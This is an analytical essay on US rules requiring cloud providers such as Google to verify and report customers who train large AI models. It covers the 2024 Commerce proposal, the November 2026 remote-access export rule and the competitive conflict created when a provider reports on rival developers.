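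Handing over even that information might have been illegal. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA argued that names and payment details would require a subpoena, and that details of the training run would require a court order or, if they revealed the content of communications, a warrant. SIIA pointed out that an executive order can't override a statute. The Act allows disclosures the customer consents to, so providers might have solved part of the problem in their contracts, but BSA thought none of the Act's exceptions fitted the proposal as written. This was probably the most serious objection to the AI reports, because BIS could not have met it just by raising the threshold.

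To avoid these problems, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own certification of whether its model met the technical conditions. BSA wanted foreign customers to report their computing use directly to the government, so that the provider would only have to check that they had done so. Under BSA's plan, the provider would never have to collect the details of a customer's model. BSA recommended this to protect privacy and confidentiality, but it would also protect a customer that competes with its provider.

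#### Reporting on competitors

None of these objections concerns a cloud provider reporting on AI developers it competes with, although another of the nearly 500 commenters may have raised the problem. Associations that represent cloud providers had little reason to raise it, while developers who rent from those providers had more.

SIIA warned that customers would not want to share confidential details of their models with a provider, but it did not mention that the provider might be building models too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition came closer to raising the issue of competition. It called customer information a valuable and closely guarded asset, and argued that resellers would suffer significant commercial harm if they had to share it with their supplier. Its comments were about identity checks on a reseller's customers, but an AI developer could make the same complaint about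 giving Google the details of its training run.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would struggle to recognise a reportable model because they are "not artificial intelligence companies" and lack the necessary staff. That may well be true of its smaller members. Google has many employees who could recognise a large training run, but many of them work on Gemini, which competes with models that some of Google's cloud customers train.

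## Which customers the proposed rule covers

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, Google would ordinarily have had nothing to report about Anthropic or Apple. Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, § 7.302(d) would have exempted that customer's account from the whole rule, including the part on AI training.

A US person is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. Anthropic and Apple are American companies, so the rule could cover them only if they had a foreign beneficial owner, who must be an individual. Google and Amazon are not beneficial owners of Anthropic because they are companies, and each also holds well under the 25 percent ownership threshold. An executive with few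 shares could be a beneficial owner by exercising "substantial control". But a British citizen who helped run Anthropic from San Francisco would be a US person because they would be located in the United States.

A customer couldn't have avoided the rule just by claiming to be American, because the provider would have had to check the claim with reasonable diligence. An American customer's account could also have lost its exclusion later. BIS wrote that the provider would have to verify the customer if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreign person. A sale of shares could therefore have brought an account under the rule during a training run.

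### Foreign developers that rent TPUs

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave four examples of covered transactions. In Example 1, the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement with a US cloud provider to train a model that meets the technical conditions, and the provider must report the transaction. Google would have had to report Cohere or AI21 Labs if either had trained a large enough model on Google's TPUs.

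Under Google Cloud's *Google Contracting Entity* (2025), customers with a billing address in Canada contract with Google Cloud Canada Corporation, and those in most of Europe or the Middle East contract with an Irish company, Google Cloud EMEA Limited. BIS wrote that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not itself a US provider, so the Canadian and Irish companies would have had no direct duty to report to the government.

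Google's American parent company would probably have had to report even when a Canadian developer dealt only with the Canadian subsidiary. The reporting duty in § 7.308 depends on what a US provider knows, and nothing in the section limits it to transactions the provider signed itself. The Canadian subsidiary would probably also count as a foreign reseller, because it supplies others with computing it gets from its parent. Google Cloud uses the term "authorized reseller" for its contracting companies in several countries, including Japan and India.

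If a foreign subsidiary also owned the machines and ran them abroad, it would be less clear who should report. The rule applies to computing that a US person owns or that someone operates on US territory. A data centre in Finland owned by a Finnish subsidiary would meet neither condition unless owning the subsidiary counts as owning its machines, which the text leaves unclear.

#### A foreign developer's American subsidiary

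A foreign developer could instead set up a Delaware company, which would be a US person, and rent TPUs through it. Only an individual can be a beneficial owner, so the provider would have to identify the people who own or control the parent company. If one person in Toronto owned half the parent, she would probably control at least 25 percent of the subsidiary, and the account would be covered.

If the parent had thousands of small shareholders, whether the rule covered the subsidiary's account would depend on the meaning of "substantial control", which BIS left undefined and asked the public to comment on. If the term means only running the subsidiary from day to day, the account may fall outside the rule, because the people who do that may all be in the United States. But if it also includes the parent's chief executive, who can presumably replace the subsidiary's managers, the rule would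 cover nearly every American subsidiary of a foreign company.

The reporting duty is also unclear when the account looks wholly American. It applies to a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and a US subsidiary that trains a model for its foreign parent seems to be acting for such a person. Yet under § 7.302(d) a verified American account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart", and the reporting duty is in that subpart. A provider could take those words literally and report nothing. Commerce could answer that the exclusion covers only accounts "opened for use by" a US person, and that this account was for the parent's use.

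Commerce's answer fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a foreign developer with many shareholders could avoid reporting just by paying an incorporation fee. The rule's wording supports the provider's answer at least as well as Commerce's, but a cautious provider would probably still report because of the penalties.

Google would ordinarily have had nothing to report about Anthropic. But because of the same conflict, Google might have had to report a training run if a foreign government had paid Anthropic to train a model for it on TPUs.

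The proposed rule doesn't make clear whether a foreign developer with an office in San Francisco is a US person. The
definition includes "any person located in the United States", and a "person" can be a company, but it contains no test for where a company is located. An office might be enough to make a French company a US person, or the company might need to have its headquarters in the United States. Commerce would presumably have rejected the first reading, because any large foreign developer can afford an office.

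### A US start-up with a foreign owner

Suppose a founder who lives in Paris and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident owns exactly 25 percent of a Delaware start-up. The threshold is "at least 25 percent", so she is a foreign beneficial owner, and Google would have to collect and verify her details before opening the account. She wouldn't count if she owned 24 percent and had no substantial control. Four such founders, each with 24 percent and no substantial control, could own 96 percent of the company without bringing it under the rule. If the founder with 25 percent moved to Boston, she would become a US person, and the rule would no longer cover the account.

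It is less clear whether Google would have to report the start-up's training. The start-up is a US person, and a company that trains a model for its own business isn't obviously acting on behalf of a shareholder. If it isn't, Google would have to check the founder's identity but not report the training. However, the U.S. Department of Commerce's list of what a report must contain begins with the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer". This suggests that the department expected reports on some American companies with foreign owners. The evidence is weak, though, because a report on a foreign customer might also need to name its beneficial owners.

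### Resellers, investments and fine-tuning

Google's foreign resellers would have had to check their own customers and report covered training. If an American developer rented TPUs through one of them, the developer's own account would be excluded, but the reseller's deal with Google would still be a transaction "by" a foreign person that could result in training a large model. Read literally, the rule might then require Google to report an American company's training run. BIS probably didn't intend that, and a more natural reading would depend on who was doing the training.

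American resellers would have counted as providers, with the same duties as Google, although a company that only resold computing could have adopted Google's Customer Identification Program by agreement. Oracle's cloud is due to offer TPUs in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Under the proposal, Oracle would have had to identify and report its own foreign customers, while Google would have had to report them only if it knew what they were training. A foreign developer that didn't want to describe its plans to Google, which makes Gemini, might have preferred to get TPUs from Oracle.

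In Example 2, a US company buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The US company must report the investment if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. It can't avoid this by arguing that it never sold any computing. The example closely resembles Google's relationship with Anthropic, except that Anthropic is American. If Anthropic's founders had set the company up in London, Google would probably have had to report its largest TPU agreements.

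The proposed rule is unclear about when a provider would have had to report an investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce defined a transaction as a transfer of value "whether proposed or completed", so a provider might have had to report while still negotiating. But the 15-day deadline would have run from the transaction "occurring", which sounds more like a signed deal. If proposals counted, the government could have learned about a foreign start-up's fundraising before it closed.

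The definition of training could also have brought in many more customers than BIS seems to have had in mind. It includes "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers fine-tuning, or adjusting a finished model with a relatively small amount of extra data. Under a threshold for pre-training, a foreign bank that downloaded a very large model and fine-tuned it on a few TPUs would be training a model that qualified, even though another company had done nearly all the computing. If BIS meant only the run that builds the model, the rule would not cover the bank. BIS would have needed to settle this when it set the technical conditions, because far more companies fine-tune large models than build them.

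### Google's own training

The proposal would probably not have covered Google's training of Gemini on its own TPUs. The reporting duty concerns transactions involving foreign persons, and Google is a US person. A "customer" is someone who contracts with a provider, and BIS described the consumer of IaaS as someone who "contracts with a third party" for access to hardware. Google's researchers make no such contract when they use Google's machines. Meta would also have had nothing to report about models it trained in its own data centres.

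The proposed rule might have treated a British subsidiary of Google as a foreign customer. Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London. Suppose a company organised under British law trains a model on its American parent's TPUs. A foreign branch of an American company is a US person, but a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law, and so a foreign person. The rule defines an account as a formal business relationship in which the provider's transactions are on record. If the parent charges the subsidiary for computing and records the charges, the arrangement looks a lot like an account. If it counted as one, Google would have had to report part of its own model development as if it were a foreign customer's.

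Google could reply that computing inside a corporate group isn't a product "offered to a consumer", and that a parent isn't a third party to its own subsidiary. This is probably closer to what BIS intended, because its discussion of definitions considers foreign subsidiaries as possible providers, not as customers of their parents. Google could also have avoided the question by having the American parent order the chips and run the job while the British researchers contributed. The duty to report would then have depended on which company in the group placed the order, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

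Executive Order 14110 dealt with American developers separately. Heim and colleagues explain that it required them to report their own large training runs to Commerce under the Defense Production Act. It also required companies to report the location and capacity of computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if the links between the machines were fast enough. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Google would therefore have reported on itself and on its foreign customers under separate provisions, but the order included no method for checking what developers reported about themselves.

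### TPUs outside Google's data centres

*Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet didn't name the buyers. By October, Meta was running finished models for its products on TPUs in its own data centres, according to *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

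A company that buys TPUs and runs them itself isn't renting infrastructure as a service, in which the customer typically doesn't manage most of the hardware. The 2024 proposal therefore would not have required Google to report what a buyer trained, even if the buyer was foreign. If the buyer kept the chips for its own use, nobody else would have had to report the training either. A foreign developer with enough money could have avoided a report by buying its chips instead of renting them, if Google was willing to sell.

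The proposed rule is easier to apply to chips in someone else's building when one company clearly runs them. In Example 4, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company on computers in a facility that a third company owns. The US company must report the training, but the building's owner does not have to. By the same logic, Google would have had to report on TPUs it operated in rented space, and Oracle on TPUs it operated and rented out. Fluidstack would have had the same duty if the company that signed the contracts counted as a US person.

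The definition is harder to apply when Google and the customer share control. Suppose a foreign developer has TPUs on its own site, but Google maintains them and manages the software that assigns work to them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's definition of IaaS includes "managed" services, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. The word "typically" in the definition also leaves room for customers who manage some of their own hardware. Commerce could therefore have argued that Google was still a provider, and Google could have replied that it was only maintaining machines the developer already had. Google's argument seems strong if the developer has bought the machines outright. It is weaker if the developer pays by the month and returns them at the end, since that is hard to distinguish from renting a dedicated machine, which the definition plainly covers.

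### Extending the duty to American developers

The 2024 proposal would have given Google a conflict of interest mainly over foreign rivals. Those known to use its TPUs, such as Cohere and AI21 Labs, are fairly small, so with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, Google might have gone years without reporting on a competitor.

Heim and colleagues suggested extending KYC to American developers of frontier models, because a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company. Developers would still report their own training runs, and the government could check those reports against cloud providers' records. Google would then hold evidence of whether Anthropic, a competitor in which it owns shares, had reported accurately.

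To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of giving the government all their usage data. Google would then have to decide whether a competitor had probably broken the rules. It would have much less discretion if it had to report every run above a fixed threshold.

The US government probably couldn't make this change by revising the 2024 proposal, because the emergency powers behind it apply to dealings with foreign persons. The Defense Production Act does reach American companies, but Heim and colleagues consider its power to demand information too limited for continuing oversight. They expect that Congress would have to pass a new law.

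## Customer checks that bind cloud providers today

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a cloud provider to tell the US government that a customer is training a large AI model. The rules that bind providers come from export controls, and BIS issued the most important one in November 2026.

### What became of the 2024 proposal

The proposal rested on two executive orders. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had told the Commerce Department to require reports on AI training. He left in place the other, Executive Order 13984, his own 2021 order on identity checks. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), dated 27 March, lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under that emergency and marks the Biden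 order as revoked. There is no public sign that Trump has revoked the 2021 order since.

BIS doesn't appear to have finalised the proposal or withdrawn it. It has been pending for almost three years, and it binds nobody.

Commerce could still finish the part on identity checks, because Executive Order 13984 calls for it. But Trump would probably have to sign a new order before BIS could require the AI reports, because the emergency law behind both orders gives its powers to the president.

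The revocation also removed the order's requirement that American developers report their own large training runs. Neither measure now requires Google to report its customers' training or its own.

### Renting a chip was not an export

Export controls were written for goods that cross borders. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't get a licence to buy an advanced chip could therefore often rent the same chip in another country.

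In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to deal with part of this problem by treating the finished model as the export. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) put export controls on the unpublished weights of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign customer that trained such a model on rented chips in the United States and then copied the weights abroad might need a licence.

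For cloud providers, the rule added a "red flag" to the know-your-customer guidance that BIS publishes for exporters. The red flag was a request to help train such a model for a company that was headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the United States and 18 close allies. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that went ahead regardless risked aiding and abetting a violation.

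Among Google's known TPU customers, AI21 Labs would have raised the red flag if it had trained a large enough model, because Israel was not on the list of allies. Canada was on the list, so Cohere would not have raised it. For AI21 Labs, Google would have had to ask a question and perhaps apply for a licence, but it would not have had to file a report on the training.

The rule also covered data centres in the allied countries. Their owners could receive advanced chips without an individual licence if they signed a certification. They promised, among other things, not to rent out the chips to train controlled models for companies from outside those countries unless BIS agreed. For large deliveries, the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification.

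BIS never enforced any of this. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

At the time of the May announcement, BIS also issued guidance about training models for Chinese companies. BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training might also need a licence, and this could include a cloud company working entirely within the United States. The guidance explained existing controls and didn't create a general duty to check customers. Cloud providers would seldom know that a model was meant for these uses, since a company training one for military intelligence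 is unlikely to tell them.

### The November 2026 rule

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS added § 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to a company covered by the rule. BIS decides each application on its merits. It did not declare that renting a chip is itself an export. The rule also tightened the checks that chip foundries make under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

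TPUs fall under these controls even though factories in Taiwan make them, because US export law also covers advanced chips that foreign factories produce with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of that provision when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. When Google sends a TPU from Taiwan to a data centre in Finland, it re-exports the chip under US law.

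The rule covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Beijing company's subsidiaries in Singapore and Delaware both count as Chinese. This is much clearer than the 2024 proposal, under which a foreign developer with many small shareholders might have avoided coverage by renting through an American subsidiary.

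The headquarters test also has a gap. Suppose Chinese investors own most of a company that has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company. Their ownership alone doesn't seem to trigger the licence requirement. But BIS expects data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so their stake should at least prompt more questions.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers or social media users, because it thought they posed less of a threat.

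#### How many TPUs reach the threshold

A "significant" volume of computing means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the unit that US export controls use for the speed of AI chips. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in multiplying matrices. Chipmakers usually count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In practice, TPP is the chipmaker's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

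Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, introduced in 2025, has a peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 4,614 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 36,912. The threshold of 12,000,000 is about 325.1 times that, so a customer crosses it with the 326th chip.

A threshold of 326 Ironwood chips is low by the standards of AI developers, at about 0.03 percent of the million TPUs in Anthropic's planned fleet. Even at full 8-bit speed, those chips would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. They are also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive each year under its exception for small orders, though Chinese companies couldn't have used that exception.

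TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how much work they do, so 400 Ironwood chips have the same TPP whether a customer rents them for a weekend or a year. This makes the check easy, because a provider can calculate TPP when the order arrives. Under a threshold based on training compute, it would have to add up months of use and guess how much of it went into one model.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, so a provider can't stay under it just by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, which seems to fit an ordinary large cloud. The firm advises companies with several sites to work out whether theirs count as linked, and whether to keep the machines that serve customers from the listed countries separate.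 A customer might still be able to split its order among unrelated providers.

#### Existing customers and later changes

The licence requirement can take effect long after the chips are delivered. If a foreign data centre starts supplying significant computing to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the centre's owner or operator, must get a licence, even if the Chinese company had no part in the original purchase. This applies to TPUs that Google has supplied to other firms. If a company like Fluidstack ran TPUs abroad and took on a Chinese customer, the company that controlled the machines could not rely on Google to get any licence required.

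Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". These operators may feel unfairly treated, since BIS had twice advised that cloud access was outside the export regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

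BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. It could still change the threshold or how providers add up linked data centres, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both. But the 90 days end only four weeks after comments close, so operators with existing Chinese customers will probably have to apply under the current rule.

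### Data centres inside the United States

The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", which could include those in the United States. But elsewhere in the document, BIS refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as data centres in third countries.

The better reading is that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. In US export law, an export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its use or user within a single foreign country. None of these happens when Google installs a TPU in Iowa and keeps it there.

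So a Chinese company could apparently rent thousands of TPUs in Iowa without this licence, while Google would need one to offer it 326 Ironwood chips in Finland. Other controls would still apply to the Iowa deal, including the military intelligence controls that BIS described in its May 2025 guidance. But if the purpose is to keep Chinese developers from training powerful models on American chips, it is strange to leave out chips in the United States, which has so many of them.

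Congress is considering a bill that could fill this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence before a foreign entity uses controlled technology through a cloud network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill regulates access rather than shipment, so it could apply to a chip that never leaves Iowa. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026.

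Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud providers to tell Commerce when they suspect that customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors see existing limits on disclosing customers' records as an obstacle, as BSA did in 2024.

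The reports would be voluntary, although Moolenaar also said the bill would require providers to verify their users' identities. A voluntary system would protect providers from some legal trouble, but it would let them choose which competitors to report.

### What a provider must find out, and what it must report

Before giving a customer more than 12,000,000 TPP in a foreign data centre, Google must know where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It must also look into who owns or controls the customer and whether the customer is renting the chips for someone else. It doesn't need to know whether the customer is training a model, or how large that model is, because BIS wrote the rule to cover computing for running models as well.

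A provider that relies on the exemption for recommender systems may want to see more of its customer's work than the rest of the rule requires. If a Chinese retailer says it wants 1,000 TPUs to recommend products, Google must either trust that description or try to check it with the unproven tools that Heim and colleagues described.

The rule's remote-access provisions require a licence but impose no general duty to report customers. BIS would learn about a particular customer when someone applied for a licence to serve it. If Google turned the customer away, it would need no licence and have nothing to file.

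A narrower reporting requirement applies to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. These shipments now require a licence, but companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Google would presumably use this exemption to send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore. The government would then, unusually, receive reports about Google's own chips, though the reports would cover shipments and not the models Google trains.

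The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule differ in almost every respect that matters to a provider:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Pending, with no legal force | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Customers covered | Foreign persons from any country | Companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and their subsidiaries |
| Trigger | Training a large model that could help in cyberattacks | More than 12,000,000 TPP, for training or running models |
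| Location of the chips | The United States, or anywhere if a US person owns them | Outside the United States |
| Provider's duty | Verify identity and report the training | Check headquarters and ownership, and obtain a licence |

The new licence requirement for remote access does not cover Cohere or AI21 Labs, because their home countries, Canada and Israel, are not on the list of arms-embargoed countries. It does not cover Anthropic, Apple or Meta either. Google therefore has no duty under this rule to report training by any AI developer known to use its TPUs.

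Chinese developers also compete with Google, and the rule gives Google considerable power over them. Google can apply for a licence to serve a Chinese competitor abroad or refuse the business. Refusing avoids the paperwork and legal risk, and it also denies the competitor access to TPUs. The 2024 proposal would have given Google less of an excuse to refuse, because a provider that reported a customer's training could normally have kept serving that customer.

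## What a provider learns by reporting on a competitor

A duty to report on customers could help Google compete with them. The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would require Google to describe a customer's training run to the government, and to do that Google would have to collect facts it wouldn't otherwise have. Some of those facts would be useful to anyone planning a competing model. The staff who collected them would work for the same company as the people who build Gemini, so the Gemini team might get to see them.

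A neutral reporting agent would use the facts only for its reports. Google's temptation to use them for other purposes depends on how much the reports would add to what it already knows, which varies widely by item.

### What Google can already see

Even without a reporting law, Google has a large customer's bills, the layout of the network that connects its chips, and records of power use and traffic. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and learned that providers often use such measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their own services.

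The measurements can show what kind of work a customer is doing as well as how much computing it uses. A very large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy while sending little data to the outside internet. The chips also exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has divided the work among them. An engineer who trains large models could probably learn something about a competitor's methods from those patterns. But providers can't normally inspect the customer's code, its training data or the settings that control how the model learns.

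Heim and colleagues call a calculation from chip-hours a theoretical estimate of computing, because the provider has to assume how heavily the chips were used. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware, such as counters inside each chip that count the instructions it has executed. The provider can use electricity consumption if nothing better is available, although it doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done. Both estimates give only an upper limit on the computing used for a training run.

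If the provider estimates a customer's computation from hardware counters, it also learns how efficiently the customer uses the chips, which is a fair indication of how good the customer's engineers are. The 2024 proposal required only an "estimated number" of operations, so Google could have made the estimate from billing records without reading the counters.

### Estimating a competitor's training run

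Apple is a good example because it has published some of the figures. The proposal would not ordinarily have covered Apple, an American company, but Google would have seen much the same thing from a foreign developer with the same cluster.

Apple (2025) trained a server model on 8,192 TPUs of the v5p type, arranged in four groups of 2,048. Each v5p has a peak speed of 459 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose that the run lasted 30 days and that the chips averaged 34 percent of their peak speed, the share that Heim and colleagues assumed for Nvidia's H100. Then:

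8,192 chips × (459 × 10^12) operations per second × 0.34 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold, which the cluster would have needed about two and a half years to reach. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and length of the run. If the chips had averaged 50 percent of peak speed, the total would have been 4.9 × 10^24, and a 60-day run would have doubled either figure. Google would have known the number of days from its own billing.

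From the amount of computing, a competitor can estimate the size of the model. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule works well for the older models listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, compared with the paper's figure of 3.14 × 10^23.

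Apple trained its server model on 13.4 trillion tokens. If training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the formula gives about 41 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, so 41 billion would be the number used per token and the whole model would be larger. Apple published how many chips and tokens it used for this stage of training, but not how many days it took. An outsider therefore has to guess the length of the run before estimating the model's size, while Google could look up the length of the run.

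Before a model's release, Google usually wouldn't know the number of tokens either. It might assume about 19 tokens for each parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model in 2022. With the same 3.3 × 10^24 operations, that gives a model of about 170 billion parameters, roughly four times too many, because Apple trained a smaller model on much more text. Google therefore couldn't reliably estimate a model's size from the amount of computing alone, but it could make quite a good estimate if it also had one other fact, such as the number of tokens, which a customer might mention in a meeting or give in a questionnaire.

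For the largest customers, the threshold itself reveals almost nothing. Anthropic plans to use up to a million TPUs. Ironwood has a peak speed of 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 34 percent of that speed, the time a million of them would need is:

10^26 ÷ (1,000,000 × 2,307 × 10^12 × 0.34) ≈ 127,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

A tenth of the fleet would take about 15 days to perform 10^26 operations. Anyone in the industry would assume that Anthropic's main training runs exceed that number, but a competitor would want to know by how much, and when the runs finish.

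### What Google would have to ask

Usage meters don't record the planned dates of a training run or the customer's security history, so Google would have had to ask the customer for both to complete its report.

When a customer rents 8,000 chips for exactly 90 days, Google can more or less infer the dates of its training run. It can infer much less about a customer that has reserved capacity for years, as Anthropic has. Google might notice from the chips' behaviour when such a customer starts a run, but a report would give it the end date in advance. After a run, developers refine and test the model before they release it. Google knows from its work on Gemini roughly how long that takes, so it could make a decent guess at the launch date by adding a few months to the end date. The guess would be wrong if the run failed or the developer decided the model wasn't good enough.

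The security questions also cover breaches outside Google's cloud, so Google could learn that someone had stolen a competitor's model from an Amazon data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce also asked for the number of operations "used in the training run", which would include any performed elsewhere. If a customer split a run between Google and Amazon, Google would have to find out how much work Amazon's chips had done before it could certify its report as complete.

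Because a run could become reportable partway through, some customers might also have to tell Google how well their models were doing. In the department's example, a US company is training a model for a foreign customer when "new insights about the model's capabilities" show that it will qualify. That company would know because it is doing the training itself, but a provider that only rents out the chips would have to ask. A cautious provider might ask regularly for interim test results, which would be more useful to a competitor than anything else a customer could disclose. BIS didn't require providers to ask, and a provider that didn't know the results would have had no duty to report them.

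### What the facts are worth

Suppose Google learned in March that in June a competitor would finish a training run ten times larger than its last one. Google could bring forward a release, cut its prices before the competitor's launch or enlarge its own next run. It could also estimate how good the new model would be from how much its own models have improved with more computing, but only roughly, because developers use different data and methods.

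Google could also use the dates as a supplier, because a customer that must finish by June will pay more for extra chips than one that can wait. A salesperson trying to win a bank's business from another AI developer would want to know that the developer had lost its model weights two years earlier and never announced it.

Much of this information loses its value once the model is released, and Apple later published how many chips it had used. But because a provider would have had only 15 days to file, it would often have held the information when it was most useful.

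The best evidence that cloud companies want information like this comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, quotes some of the companies' internal documents. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" to developing advanced models itself, and at least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The FTC also found that a cloud company had been receiving weekly figures on revenue trends, and that someone at one of the five companies had written about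 the risk of cloud partners "cloning" developers' research.

These documents are more persuasive than the warnings in a prospectus, because the companies wrote many of them for their own use. But they are limited as evidence about Google, because the FTC removed the names and readers can't tell which cloud company wrote what. The companies had also agreed to share much of this information, and in some cases their contracts required it. The documents show that cloud companies value a developer's plans and results, but not that any company took information it had collected for one purpose and used it for another.

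The FTC's staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported the report only in part, and he became the agency's chairman days later. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), published that August, the law firm Troutman called the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. This affects whether the FTC will act, but has much less bearing on what the companies wrote.

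### Who inside Google could use them

Google's published terms give customers some protection. In a version of its cloud contract for US government customers, Google promises to use the other side's confidential information only to exercise its rights and fulfil its obligations under the agreement. The planned dates of a training run would presumably be confidential, and telling Gemini's managers about them wouldn't fulfil any obligation to the customer. A customer with this clause could sue if it found out. The clause less clearly covers what Google measures on its own machines, since the customer arguably hasn't disclosed that information.

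Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice* covers some of those measurements. Google collects usage records and performance metrics as part of what it calls Service Data. Only employees, contractors and agents who need the data to process it for Google may access it, and Google can dismiss those who break their confidentiality obligations.

The permitted purposes are broad, though. Google may use Service Data to improve its cloud services, combine it with information from its other products, and analyse its own "product and business operations". Google Cloud sells Gemini, so a manager could argue that studying how customers train models helps improve a cloud service. That would be a strained reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

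The notice may not cover the most sensitive facts, because its Japanese version defines Service Data as personal information, and the number of chips that Cohere rented in May is information about a company. In its *Privacy Resource Center*, Google Cloud promises never to sell customer data or Service Data to third parties, but that promise doesn't cover sharing with the Gemini team, which is part of Google. Large customers negotiate their own contracts and may have obtained stricter terms, while smaller ones probably have to accept something close to the standard version.

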